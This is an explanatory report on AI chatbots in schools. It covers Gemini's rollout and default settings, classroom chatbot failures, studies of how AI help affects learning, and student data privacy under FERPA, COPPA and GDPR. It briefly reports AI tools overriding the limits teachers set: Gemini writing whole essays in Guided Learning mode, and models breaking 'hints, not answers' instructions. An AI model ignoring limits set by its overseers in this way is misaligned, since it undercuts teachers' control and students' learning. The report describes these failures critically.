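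Google promises in *The Gemini app is now available to all education users* (2025) that nobody reviews school users' data. This is good for privacy, but it means that Google shouldn't be reading the chats to look for failures. District administrators can read the transcripts. With clear rules and the names removed, they could have trained staff read a random sample, count how often students raise personal problems and record how Gemini replies.

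Common Sense Media's testing institute takes money from industry, including some of the companies whose products it rates. In early 2026 the organization was also working with OpenAI, one of Google's main competitors, on a California ballot initiative about children's safety online, according to CalMatters' *AI images scandalized a California elementary school*. But the assessment reproduces parts of the conversations, so readers can judge the worst replies for themselves.

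### Why students can leave a teacher's chatbot

Google lets teachers write custom instructions for Gemini and save them as a "Gem", which they can share with a class. A science teacher might make one that gives hints about a density experiment but doesn't write up the results. A student frustrated by this can open standard Gemini on the same school account and paste in the worksheet. Common Sense Media found no setting that restricts students to the Gem or blocks standard Gemini. Even carefully written and tested instructions apply only while the student chooses to use the Gem.

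Gemini's Guided Learning mode, which asks questions to help students work through a problem, has the same weakness. Students could switch it off at any time, and even with it on, Gemini sometimes wrote whole essays and completed uploaded worksheets.

The teacher may never find out that a student has left. Google keeps the transcripts in an archive called Vault, which administrators can search but ordinary teachers, who know the students, can't. An administrator may be responsible for thousands of students and get no alert to check a conversation. In *Google Workspace for K-12*, LHRIC, a technology service for schools in New York's lower Hudson Valley, warns administrators that Gemini's filters are "not perfect" and advises steering users towards topics covered in class, which is hard to do without seeing what they type.

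Other companies have made different choices. SchoolAI's *Historic Figure Chatbot* lets the teacher read every student's chat. Education Week describes a test of a chatbot posing as Agatha Christie. It declined to discuss Marvel films because they came after her time, and suggested talking about her books instead. If a student had asked about the films in class, the platform would have alerted the teacher.

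Google has begun to address the problem. In *Building AI tailored for education, with educators in the lead*, Mennuti (2026) announced that teachers would soon be able to lock students' screens to Guided Learning during a lesson, and promised them more information about how students were using the AI activities. The lock requires a paid edition or add-on and a Chromebook for every student. It should help in lessons, but not with homework or with a student who writes to Gemini late at night.

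Schools can't stop determined students from using chatbots, but they have more responsibility for a chatbot they provide than for one students find on their own. Michael Martin, the principal of a high school in Plymouth, Ohio, told Education Week that nearly all his students could already use Gemini on their phones. Jiang (2026), in *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students*, reports that he had kept it off at school because his teachers hadn't had training.

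### Who decides whether Gemini is on

Google opened the Gemini app to school users of all ages in June 2025. In August 2026 it made the Gemini tab in Google Classroom available to students of any age, who could use it to turn their course materials into quizzes and flashcards or ask for help with assignments. Until then, the tab had been on by default only for students aged 18 and over.

Google (2026) explained in a notice on August 4 that students would see the tab only if their administrators had already given them access to Gemini or to Gemini Notebook, its tool for studying documents. Gemini in Classroom stayed off for students in districts that had switched it off. But districts that had agreed to the app had not agreed to put it beside every assignment, and the change began six days after the notice, on August 10. Google said it had announced the plan in June, which gave schools time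 to prepare, but Martin learned of it from a news story.

Google's approach was unusual. Microsoft's Copilot is off for school students by default, and administrators can turn it on only for those aged 13 and over. OpenAI's free workspace for teachers excludes students, and Anthropic doesn't let minors use Claude. Torney, in *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools*, objected that Google's change "defaults to adoption, rather than permission" and repeated the high-risk rating from January.

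On November 3 Google said it would reverse the default, so that its search engine and its Gemini products, including the Classroom tab, would be "entirely off" for school students until an administrator turned them on (SmarterArticles, *Google Gemini in Classrooms*, 2026). Kitson's *Google turns off AI for schoolchildren by default* (2026) reports that the decision followed criticism that Google was pushing AI on students while schools were still debating it. The change will start in the United States and then apply worldwide, but Google had not set a date, according to AFP's *Google To Turn Off its AI Tools For School Children By Default* (2026).

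The new default lets districts check the product before students use it, a chance they should have had in August. It doesn't change how Gemini replies to a distressed student once a district has turned the chatbot on. Phillips (2026) also announced in *Designing responsible AI for learning* that Google was bringing Guided Learning to Search and Classroom. Guided Learning may help with homework, but there is no obvious reason it would make the chatbot better at recognizing psychosis.

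### Unsuitable output from tools made for schools

In a well-known failure from January 2025, someone asked a SchoolAI chatbot posing as Anne Frank, "Who killed you?" Following its instructions, the chatbot replied that she had died of illness in a concentration camp and suggested focusing on a better future. Anne Frank did die of typhus in Bergen-Belsen, but the answer left out the Nazis. Futurism called the chatbot an affront to her memory.

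SchoolAI had made this chatbot itself and featured it in its public collection, so a teacher could reasonably have assumed that someone had checked it. SchoolAI's *Strengthening ethical AI in classrooms* (2025) says the instructions told the chatbot to keep answers short, stay in character and stick to a lesson theme. The company found nothing in them that would directly minimize the Holocaust. The instructions were harmless on their own, but an outside user found that they caused trouble when combined with a question their writers hadn't planned for.

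The company then told its historical chatbots to answer hard questions directly and to add context outside the character's voice. The revised reply names Bergen-Belsen and adds a note about the Nazi regime, but the character still says that "despite the tragedy" she believed in people's goodness. Anne Frank wrote something like this in her diary before her arrest, but nobody knows whether she still believed it in the camp. Teachers can make similar chatbots just by entering a name, so they would need to know the history well enough to notice such a problem.

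The Anne Frank chatbot's answer came to light outside any reported lesson, but in December 2025 a child encountered a fault in another product while doing a school assignment. Fourth graders at Delevan Drive Elementary School in Los Angeles had to write a book report on *Pippi Longstocking* and either draw a cover or make one with AI. One girl used Adobe Express for Education, design software that her teacher had provided, and asked for "long stockings a red headed girl with braids sticking straight out." The software produced sexualized images of women in lingerie and bikinis. CalMatters reports that other parents got similar results on school-issued Chromebooks.

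A filter for bad words would not have caught the girl's request. The image model had probably learned to associate long stockings with lingerie, so a safeguard would have had to check the picture as well as the request. Adobe said in 2024 that it had guardrails on both, and it advertised the tool's generative features as "Designed to Be Safe for the Classroom". It said it changed the software within 24 hours of hearing about the images. Its vice president of education didn't answer CalMatters's questions about how the company had vetted the tool before release.

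It is also unclear what the district had checked. One parent told the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, that the software came through Schoology, which she described as the district's platform for approved material. If the district did approve Adobe Express, it may have done so before Adobe added the image generator, which CalMatters describes as recent. Districts can turn off Adobe's generative features. Los Angeles's 2023 rules had required children under 13 to agree not to use AI tools. If those rules still applied, a class of nine- and ten-year-olds shouldn't have had the AI option.

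The images became public because a parent at home saw one and contacted other families. Anyone who looks at the screen can notice a picture like this, but a bad answer in a private chat may never be seen by anyone except the student. The small number of documented incidents is therefore weak evidence that harmful replies are rare.

Teachers may also be afraid to test a tool in advance because the company could penalize them for it. *Inappropriate Adobe Express AI Image Output* (2026), a blog post by a teacher in Wales, describes a conversation with a primary school's digital lead who had worried about Adobe Express before the incident became public. He wanted to know what innocent requests might produce but was afraid to test it properly in case the company flagged or locked his account. Companies could solve this cheaply by giving schools a test account with students' settings, where staff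 could type the worst things they could think of without being penalized.

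## What AI help does to students' learning

A chatbot can give a student a correct and harmless answer and still leave them worse prepared for the exam. Cognitive offloading means letting a tool do thinking that the student was meant to do. Some offloading is sensible, such as using a calculator in a physics lesson to concentrate on the physics. Offloading becomes a problem when the tool takes over the step the lesson was supposed to teach.

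### One equation and three kinds of help

Suppose an eighth grader has to solve 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5. Multiplying out the bracket gives 3x − 12 = 2x + 5, and collecting the terms gives x = 17. But the student multiplies only the x by 3, writes 3x − 4 = 2x + 5, gets x = 9 and asks a chatbot for help.

If the chatbot replies with the full solution, the student can copy it in half a minute. A careful student might compare it with their own attempt and find the missing multiplication, but they don't have to, and the only skill they still practise is reading.

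After a hint such as "the 3 multiplies both terms in the bracket", the student still has to rewrite the line and solve the equation. But the chatbot has found the mistake, and in an exam the student will have to find mistakes alone.

The chatbot could also ask, "What do you get on each side if x is 9?" The left side comes to 15 and the right side to 23, so the student learns that the answer is wrong and has to look for the reason. They also practice a check that works on any equation. This is the slowest kind of help, and a student who never understood brackets may not know what to do next. That student might learn more from the full solution.

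### The experiment with Turkish high school students

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2025) reports the best-known test of these differences. The test took place in a large Turkish high school in fall 2023, with nearly 1,000 students from about fifty classes in grades 9 to 11, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Over four 90-minute mathematics sessions, one group practiced with a GPT-4 chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, a second used a GPT-4 chatbot that gave hints based on teachers' guidance and withheld the answers, and a third practiced without AI. Afterwards, everyone took an exam without AI.

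| Group | Practice grades, compared with no AI | Exam grades, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot with teacher-designed hints | 127% higher | About the same |

The percentages are relative, so if the students without AI had averaged 60 out of 100 in the exam, those who had used the ordinary chatbot would have averaged about 50.

The hint version avoided the harm but did not measurably improve exam results, although it is often cited as the solution. Its users did better in practice, but KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students who did the problems on their own matched them in the exam.

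This study covered one school and used a model that is now old. Newer models make far fewer mistakes in mathematics, but that probably wouldn't remove the harm, since a student can copy a correct solution as easily as a wrong one.

### Why better practice can go with a worse exam

Teachers can normally judge from a practice score what a student can do. If the student used a chatbot, the score reflects what the two can do together, but the student will have to take the exam without the chatbot. In *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*, Barnard, Fesler and Loeb draw the same distinction between completing a task and learning from it.

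Suppose two students each attempt 20 equations like the one above. The first tries to multiply out all the brackets alone and gets 11 equations right. The second asks the chatbot for the first line of 15 of them and gets 19 right. The second student scores higher but gets only a quarter as much practice at multiplying out brackets, the step that causes most of the mistakes.

*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a Stanford research review (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), lists "desirable difficulties" among the principles of learning relevant to AI help. These are challenges that lower students' scores during practice but help them remember more later. A chatbot can remove them along with the pointless difficulties, and students may not notice the loss.

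In an experiment in England by Kreijkes and colleagues, 344 students aged 14 and 15 studied two texts by taking notes, using a GPT-3.5 chatbot or doing both. Students understood and remembered the least when they used only the chatbot, yet they preferred it and thought it helped more. Walker, Fesler and colleagues summarize this and dozens of other studies in their November 2026 update of the Stanford review.

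Offloading seems to happen outside experiments too. Rismanchian and colleagues examined 3.2 million interactions on ALEKS, a mathematics practice platform. They compared text problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, with problems that depend on a graph. After ChatGPT came out, older students spent less time on the text problems when unsupervised. In supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer on text problems fell by about 25 percent relative to graph problems. A student who would have answered 70 percent of text problems correctly would instead answer about 64 percent correctly.

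The researchers couldn't see who had used a chatbot, so something other than chatbot use may have changed between the two kinds of problem. But it is hard to think of another reason students would spend less time on text problems specifically when they were unsupervised. Rismanchian told FutureEd, an education policy center, that the same "cognitive surrender" could be happening in writing and science.

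### Whether a chatbot should withhold the answer

England's product standards tell developers that chatbots should not give full answers by default, but the evidence from more recent experiments is less clear. Cao and colleagues gave 199 US college students feedback from GPT-5, in an experiment described by Walker and colleagues. Some students got the answer and an explanation at once, while others first got encouragement, prompts and hints. The students who got the answer immediately did better on the later test.

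An AI answer that includes an explanation can serve as a worked example, which is often a good way to teach a beginner. The explanation seems to matter. Blasco and Charisi found that among 122 high school students in Belgium and Spain, those whose chatbot showed its reasoning step by step did better than those who got only the solution. Adding educational prompts to a chatbot may not improve learning. Fütterer and colleagues gave 241 German students in grades 7 to 9 a GPT-4o chatbot with or without prompts about study strategies and the usefulness of the topic, and found no significant difference in what they learned.

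Even an ordinary chatbot can help students learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 US undergraduates studied an unfamiliar technical topic and wrote an essay about it, with or without AI. The AI group scored higher on a test taken without AI straight afterwards and still had a smaller lead a week later. They had spent less time writing and more time reading and searching for information, so handing some of the work to AI may have freed time for learning, as a calculator can in physics.

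The lead lasted for students who used the AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them. But the students chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn. They were also adults in a supervised session with a test at the end, which gave them more reason to ask for explanations than a 13-year-old has when doing homework at night.

The experiments are reasonably consistent if what matters is what the student does after reading the chatbot's reply. The Turkish students could go straight on to the next problem. A teacher can easily change this by requiring students to solve a similar problem without the chatbot after each one they needed help with.

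### Trials in US middle schools

A tutor that withholds answers also has to be one that students will use. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial of Khanmigo, the AI tutor from the education nonprofit Khan Academy, in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Students used it alongside Khan Academy's exercises in their daily remedial mathematics sessions. The tutor was configured to coach students without giving them answers.

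Over a school year, the students gained about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations in mathematics. A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread, and a gain of this size would move a student from the middle of the national ranking to about the 53rd percentile. Earlier studies found similar gains from Khan Academy without AI, so the exercises alone may explain the improvement.

Nearly every student tried Khanmigo, but the median student wrote to it on only a third of the days they practiced. Students used it in just 17 percent of the sessions where they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on a suggested prompt. Chalkbeat reports that others were off topic or tried to get the tutor to give the answer. The trial therefore mostly shows what happens when a school provides a tutor without ensuring that students use it, and offers little evidence of how well the tutor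 teaches students who work with it seriously.

In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tried to give students a reason to use the help. More than 6,000 middle school students in the same county practiced on a platform with videos, exercises and worked solutions. The researchers randomly assigned whether each student also had an AI tutor that avoided direct answers, and whether the student had to get three questions in a row right before moving on. Under that rule, a student who gets one answer from the tutor still has to solve the next question.

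Students with the tutor finished about one fewer question in the first exercise, but they needed fewer attempts to recover from mistakes. A week later, students who had both the tutor and the three-in-a-row rule scored about three percentage points higher on the first topic they had practiced than those who had only the rule. The two groups scored essentially the same on the matching topic that they hadn't practiced.

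The gain was only marginally significant, so chance could fairly easily have produced it, and it came from one short assignment. But the comparison is unusually fair because the other students had the same platform without AI. Oreopoulos told FutureEd that there were "at least some hints" of a benefit over no AI.

### When a teacher or tutor stays involved

Several of the better results come from trials that kept an adult in the conversation. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google and Eedi, a British mathematics platform, tested LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching. The trial involved 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five UK schools. When a student got a question wrong, the platform offered a prewritten hint, a chat with a human tutor or a chat in which a human tutor approved or changed each message LearnLM drafted.

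The most useful measure was whether students could answer the first question on the next topic. After a session with LearnLM, 66.2 percent could, compared with 60.7 percent after a human tutor alone and 56.2 percent after a hint. LearnLM's advantage over human tutors could plausibly be anywhere from −1.4 to 12.4 percentage points, so it may have been no better, but its advantage over hints is much more certain.

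The tutors approved about three-quarters of LearnLM's messages unchanged, and a later review found only five factual errors in 3,617 messages. Tutors most often changed a message because of its pace, since the model often kept asking questions after the student had understood or lost patience. An unsupervised chatbot would have kept asking, which may help explain why so few of the Tennessee students wanted to talk to their chatbot.

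Tutor CoPilot, a Stanford tool, suggests replies to human tutors as they chat online with students. The tutors can edit the suggestions, ignore them or ask for new ones. In a randomized trial in spring 2024, students whose tutors had the tool were four percentage points more likely to master a topic, according to Stanford SCALE's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring*. The students of inexperienced and low-rated tutors gained the most. Tutors with the tool asked more guiding questions and gave away fewer answers.

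The Turkish trial of an AI assistant for teachers, which had slightly lowered students' motivation, found the opposite. Walker and colleagues report that the assistant, which ran on GPT-4o, didn't change average exam scores, but scores fell among students of the weaker teachers. One possible reason is that Tutor CoPilot suggested what to say next to a particular student, while the Turkish teachers mostly used their assistant to produce whole sets of materials, which take more expertise to judge, and changed little in them.

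The strongest positive result from schools comes from Sierra Leone. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google and Fab AI, reports a randomized trial with 1,763 junior secondary students in 48 mathematics classes. For eight weeks, half the classes used Gemini's Guided Learning mode in about half their lessons. Students worked in pairs on objectives their teacher set, and the teacher led discussions. Their mathematics scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations compared with normal teaching, roughly enough to move a student from the 50th to the 60th percentile.

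Google DeepMind (2026) equates this with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. That implies a typical year there adds only about 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations, but the gain is still large for an eight-week program. Google was testing its own product, though, and the lessons changed in several ways at once. Working in pairs and discussing the results might have helped without Gemini. Students who were already better at mathematics gained more.

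### What carries over to a chatbot made in an hour

Specialists built or adapted most of the tutors in these trials. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, LearnLM received the full question, the student's wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception behind it. The hint version in Turkey had guidance from teachers. *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (2026) mentions a successful tutor with "content-rich" prompts in a Harvard physics course. A teacher with only an hour to set up a chatbot is more likely to write "give hints, not answers" and leave the rest to the model, which will sometimes break even that rule.

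The closest evidence on teacher-made tools is encouraging. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), instructors designed whatever AI support they thought would suit their courses. The trial ran from spring 2025 to spring 2026 with 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied statistics, data analysis and similar subjects. Within groups of similar classes, the researchers randomly chose which would get the AI immediately and which would wait at least a term. They then compared exam scores with those from the same courses in earlier years.

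Scores in supervised, in-person exams rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the researchers gave each class equal weight and by 0.32 when they gave each student equal weight. The first figure could plausibly be from 0.02 to 0.51, so the benefit might be tiny or very large. Students didn't become measurably more engaged or satisfied.

Students in the waiting classes could presumably still use ChatGPT. If so, the trial compared instructor-designed AI with whatever students would have used anyway, which is the choice many high schools now face. The instructors also knew which group they were in and may have put extra effort into the rest of the course. The researchers sensibly dropped classes whose exams allowed AI, but they decided this only after the trial had begun.

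These instructors had far more than an hour, with video meetings every two months, two workshops, a library of sample instructions and a platform developed with Google. They had to test their chatbots carefully before students used them, and one instructor never released a chatbot because its answers weren't accurate enough and there was no time to fix them. The chatbots ranged from exam-practice tutors to role-plays in which students questioned simulated people or organizations, and the trial was too small to show which worked. The students were adults who had chosen the course.

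The result supports putting a teacher's knowledge of the class into a chatbot, but it doesn't show that any chatbot a teacher makes will help. For five set problems, a schoolteacher could copy one part of the method in a few minutes by pasting in the correct solutions and the two or three mistakes that students make every year. A short paper quiz a week later would show whether students remembered what they had practised.

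### How little is known about younger students

*Schools are experimenting with AI with little evidence or policy*, an NPR report from September (Gaines, 2026), calls the research on how AI can help students "extremely limited". Fesler and colleagues used the same words in March. At that time, none of the 20 studies that met their standard for strong evidence of cause and effect had looked at students using AI in US schools.

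By the November update the total had grown to 52 studies. Five of the new ones were about students in US schools, but only two of those were randomized trials, one with 58 students. Most of the new research was done at universities. Few studies ran longer than a term, and Walker and colleagues found no evidence on whether gains last.

The evidence is thinnest for young children, the group people worry about most. The two reviews list no randomized trial in which children below sixth grade used a chatbot themselves. Unlike a high school or college student, a seven-year-old who has a chatbot do a subtraction may not have learned to subtract yet, and will need subtraction for nearly everything that follows in mathematics. Young children are also still learning to notice when they don't understand something, as *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated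 human–AI collaboration* points out, so they are less able to judge whether they need help or just want the work to be over.

Many adults share this concern. In a RAND survey, 61 percent of parents and 55 percent of high school students thought that more AI use could harm students' critical thinking, but only 22 percent of district leaders did (eSchool News, *AI use is on the rise, but is guidance keeping pace?*). In an NPR/Ipsos poll, 54 percent of teachers said AI makes these skills harder to build (Axios, *AI backlash comes to the classroom*, 2026). Such polls measure worry, and people can be wrong about what harms or helps children.

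The best argument for guided AI is that many students would otherwise have little help. One-to-one tutoring works well, but most families and schools can't afford much of it. A 14-year-old who is stuck on an equation at nine in the evening, with nobody at home who remembers algebra, may otherwise leave the page blank or copy an answer from ordinary ChatGPT. In the British trial, students did better with a supervised chatbot than with prewritten hints, and the classes in Sierra Leone made real progress. If a school offers nothing until the evidence is complete, the students who miss out will be those without private tutors.

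The students who most need help don't necessarily benefit most from AI. The Tennessee students, who were in remedial sessions, mostly ignored their tutor, and in Sierra Leone the stronger students pulled further ahead. A chatbot could therefore raise average performance while widening the gap between stronger and weaker students.

The experiments support a fairly narrow worry about lost practice. The Turkish students did worse on topics they had studied for a few sessions, and they could presumably have caught up with more practice. No study has shown that AI does lasting damage to children's ability to think, but none has followed them long enough to rule it out. Trying a guided tool seems reasonable for teenagers who have a teacher nearby and take tests without AI. The case for waiting is stronger for children who are still learning to read and calculate, because the benefits are also unproven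 and later work depends on the practice they would miss.

Stanford researchers gave an AI literacy tutor to elementary students in two high-poverty districts and planned two 30-minute sessions a week. The children averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in the other, according to LA School Report. Robinson, one of the researchers, said in Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) that this didn't necessarily mean AI tutoring doesn't work, because the children never used it enough to find out.

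## Where student data goes

Tutoring software collects very little about children who use it for two minutes a week, but a teacher can give a chatbot far more information about them by pasting in text once.

Suppose a fourth-grade teacher wants a reading plan for a student called Daniel. She copies his file into a chatbot, including his full name, his dyslexia diagnosis, two years of test scores and a note that he has lived with his grandmother since January. A minute later she has a decent six-week plan. What happens to the file next depends mostly on which account she is using, but the screen looks much the same whichever one it is.

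Removing the student's name would protect him less than the teacher might expect. Say eight fourth graders at the school have dyslexia. If four of them are boys and only one of those boys lives with his grandmother, anyone who knows the school can work out who he is. The teacher needs to include his test scores and probably his diagnosis to get a useful plan, but not who he lives with, so she should leave that out too.

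### A free personal account

If the teacher uses her own ChatGPT account, OpenAI provides both the tool and the model. Her browser sends Daniel's file to OpenAI, the model generates a plan, and the software saves the whole chat in her history. According to its guide to consumer data, OpenAI stores content on its own systems and those of its service providers, in the United States and elsewhere. A limited number of its staff and contractors may open a chat to investigate abuse, give support, deal with legal matters or, unless the user has opted out, improve the models. In the same guide, OpenAI asks users not to enter sensitive information that they wouldn't want anyone to review or use, which surely includes a child's diagnosis.

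OpenAI may also use the chat to train its models. According to its page *What if I want to keep my history on*, training is on by default for Free, Plus and Pro accounts, so paying for a personal subscription doesn't turn it off. Users can opt out, but according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, this protects only new conversations. Even after opting out, a teacher who rates a reply, for example by clicking the thumbs-up on Daniel's plan, may send the entire conversation for training.

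Training doesn't put Daniel's file in a database that other users can search. Models sometimes reproduce passages from their training text, but this is less likely for text they saw only once, and OpenAI tries to reduce the personal information in its training data, so the chance of a stranger reading about Daniel this way is probably small. If the teacher deletes the chat, OpenAI removes it within 30 days, with some exceptions, but that doesn't undo any training that has already happened.

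According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, updated in October 2026, human reviewers read some chats from personal Gemini accounts, and Google keeps those chats for up to three years even if the user deletes them. It deletes other saved chats after 18 months unless the user chooses a different period. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers. This protects the teacher's identity but not Daniel's, because his name is in the text.

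Both products have more private settings. OpenAI doesn't train on ChatGPT's temporary chats but may keep a copy for up to 30 days. Google keeps temporary Gemini chats for 72 hours and doesn't train on them, although people may still review them for safety. These settings are worth using, but the school still has no agreement with either company.

### A school account under contract

With an approved AI teacher assistant, the file usually passes through more companies. The teacher signs in with her district login and pastes the same text. The tool's company adds its system prompt and sends everything to the model's company, which returns the plan. Either company may keep a log. The district typically has a contract only with the tool's company, so Daniel's protection depends on what that company has arranged with the model's company.

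SchoolAI states in *We are committed to data privacy* that its agreements with OpenAI and Microsoft prevent both companies from saving personal student data or training on it. Other companies try to send less of this data. Chalkbeat's *AI tools and student data* (2024) reports that Khanmigo and MagicSchool warn teachers not to enter students' personal details and try to detect and delete any that they do enter. Software like this can probably catch a full name or a student number, but it would have more trouble with indirect details, such as a mention of a student's grandmother.

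A district can also contract directly with a model company. For Gemini under a school account, Google promises no human review and no training outside the school's own domain without permission. Administrators decide how long to keep chats and can check logs of how staff use Gemini, which helps if someone has pasted in a file they shouldn't have.

OpenAI and Anthropic also offer free versions for US schoolteachers, through a district or to individuals who prove that they work at a school (OpenAI, *ChatGPT for Teachers*; Anthropic, *Claude for Teachers*). District administrators can get access to teachers' chats in both products, so a teacher can't assume that her school account is private from her employer.

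| Company and account | Training on chats | Who may read them | How long the company keeps them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, personal ChatGPT | Yes, unless the user opts out | Some staff and contractors, including to improve models | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days, with exceptions |
| Google, personal Gemini | Yes, unless the user turns off "Keep activity" | Human reviewers, for a subset of chats | 18 months by default, or up to three years after review |
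| OpenAI, ChatGPT for Teachers | Not by default | Some staff and contractors, for support, abuse and legal matters | Student data until the agreement ends |
| Google, Gemini on a school account | Not without permission | No human reviewers without permission | Up to 36 months, as administrators decide |
| Anthropic, Claude for Teachers | No | Staff who need access | Until deleted, or up to 30 days after a district leaves |

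The school accounts are clearly better for Daniel, but a district has to take much of this on trust because it can't inspect a company's training data. Sparks (2026), in *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI*, writes that teachers often can't know whether uploaded work could end up training a model. To address this, Microsoft's agreement with the American Federation of Teachers bans selling student data or using it for advertising, and subjects the company to audits and annual certification, according to Fortune (2026). The right to audit is more useful than another promise, provided that someone uses it. Since November 1, any US district has been able to add the agreement's protections to its contract without renegotiating the rest, according to Microsoft's *AI Safety and Privacy Standard Fact Sheet*.

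### When a software company counts as a school official

The main US law on school records, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), generally requires a parent's written consent before a school discloses identifiable information from a student's records. This information includes names and indirect identifiers, such as a date of birth. When the teacher pastes Daniel's file into an AI tool, she discloses it to an outside company, so she needs either his guardian's consent or an exception.

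The usual exception to FERPA's consent rule is for a "school official", which can be a software company. The U.S. Department of Education's *Who is a "school official" under FERPA?* lists four conditions. The company must do work that the school would otherwise give its own employees. The school must directly control how the company uses and keeps the records. The company may use the records only for the purpose for which the school disclosed them, and it faces limits on sharing them further. The company must also fit the definition of a school official in the school's annual notice to parents.

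A personal account almost certainly fails this test. The company decides how long to keep the chat and may use it to improve its products, a purpose unrelated to teaching Daniel to read. Turning off training prevents that use, but the school still has no control over the data.

FERPA doesn't require a written contract. The Privacy Technical Assistance Center's *Protecting Student Privacy While Using Online Educational Services* (2014), guidance from the same department, says a signed contract is the usual way to establish direct control, but a company's standard terms may be enough if the school or district agrees to them. This guidance is old and formally covers only services that students or parents use, so it leaves out chatbots that only teachers use, although the four conditions apply to those too.

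### What happens when a teacher clicks "accept"

To create a ChatGPT for Teachers workspace, a teacher ticks a box for the terms and the student data agreement and selects "Agree and Continue", according to OpenAI's sign-up instructions. Under OpenAI's *Teacher Access Terms*, doing so guarantees that her school has authorized her to accept the terms on its behalf. OpenAI checks that she works at a school, but this does not establish that she can sign contracts for it.

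The version of the student data agreement that OpenAI (2025) uses for these accounts contains the terms FERPA seems to require. It makes OpenAI a school official under the customer's "direct control and supervision", limits what OpenAI may do with student data and requires its subcontractors to protect the data just as strictly. The school's duties include obtaining any consent the law requires and telling families about a breach.

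If the principal has never heard of the agreement, the school can't be supervising OpenAI or carrying out those duties. The school may not even have a contract, because an employee normally can't bind an employer without authority, and few classroom teachers have authority to sign for a district. A teacher who accepted the agreement in good faith could then have disclosed Daniel's records without a valid exception and broken her own promise to OpenAI.

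The department's 2014 guidance gives two examples. In one, which it presents as good practice, a teacher picks a service from her district's approved list and clicks "accept" on its terms. In the other, a teacher accepts an app's terms without reading them, and the terms let the company use students' information to sell merchandise. When the district discovers this, it finds that the terms violate FERPA, blocks the app and starts negotiating to have the data deleted. Only the first teacher was acting under a district policy. The Privacy Technical Assistance Center (2016) repeated the warning that click-to-accept agreements can lead to FERPA violations, depending on what they contain.

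OpenAI promotes the product for work with student data, yet the terms the teacher accepted forbid using its output about a person for any purpose that could have a "legal or material impact" on them, and list educational decisions as an example. A draft that she checks and rewrites may well be acceptable, but an IEP copied straight from the chatbot seems hard to reconcile with this rule. The terms also cap OpenAI's total liability for a free account at $100, as far as the law allows, or about 83 cents per student if a breach exposed 120 students.

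On its help page, Anthropic tells teachers with individual accounts not to enter identifiable student information unless their school or district has authorized them to make that decision. This is the right instruction, but it works only if teachers read the page.

A contract that covers many districts at once works better, especially for small districts without a lawyer. OpenAI has announced agreements covering ChatGPT for Teachers in states including Vermont, Virginia and Washington, and a separate agreement for California.

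Daniel's grandmother couldn't sue the school under FERPA. The Congressional Research Service's *The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA)* explains that the law gives families no right to do so and leaves enforcement mainly to an office in the Education Department. She could complain to that office only if she found out about the chat.

### COPPA and New York's Education Law 2-d

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) covers personal information that commercial online services collect from children under 13, so it probably doesn't apply when a teacher types in the information. If a student under 13 used the chatbot directly, the company would need verifiable consent from a parent or guardian. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the law, has long allowed schools to give this consent for parents in limited circumstances.

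The commission's amended rule took effect in June 2025, but companies had until April 22, 2026 to comply with most of it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Dupree and Bates (2026) warn in *COPPA's Amended Rule Is Now in Full Effect* that companies that missed the deadline now risk enforcement. An earlier draft would have written the school's power to consent into the rule, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The commission dropped this provision to avoid conflicting with expected changes to the FERPA regulations, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2025). Schools therefore still depend on the commission's guidance, and lawyers still disagree about how COPPA applies to much of the software schools use.

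New York has a stricter state law, Education Law 2-d. New York City Public Schools tells parents that the law requires every vendor to sign an agreement about how it will handle student information, explain what it collects and how it protects the data, and meet recognized security standards. The city checks these requirements when it reviews software. A teacher ticking a box is unlikely to satisfy such a law. The city also forbids staff to accept free software that would normally cost money, so a teacher who signs up alone for a free premium product could break that rule too.

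### Data protection in the UK and the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK's very similar version assign roles according to who decides how to use the data. A school that decides to use Daniel's records is the "controller", and a company that handles them only on the school's instructions is a "processor". The two must have a binding written contract, whereas under FERPA one is only advisable. The teacher normally acts for the school, so her own click doesn't make her the controller. Anthropic's page calls the individual teacher the controller, but it describes a product for US schools.

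Daniel's diagnosis is health data, so the school needs a specific legal ground for using it, as well as an ordinary legal basis for using his records. If the use is likely to put people at high risk, the school must also assess that risk in writing beforehand. Google publishes a guide to help public bodies assess Gemini. In England, the government's product standards add privacy requirements for AI tools in schools.

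When a teacher uses a personal Gemini account, Google does more than follow a school's instructions. Its privacy notice cites its contract with the user as the legal basis for answering requests. It cites "legitimate interests" for improving its products and for processing information about other people at a user's request. Daniel has no contract with Google, and legitimate interests alone aren't enough for health data. The school would also need its own justification for disclosing the file, and it would probably struggle to find one.

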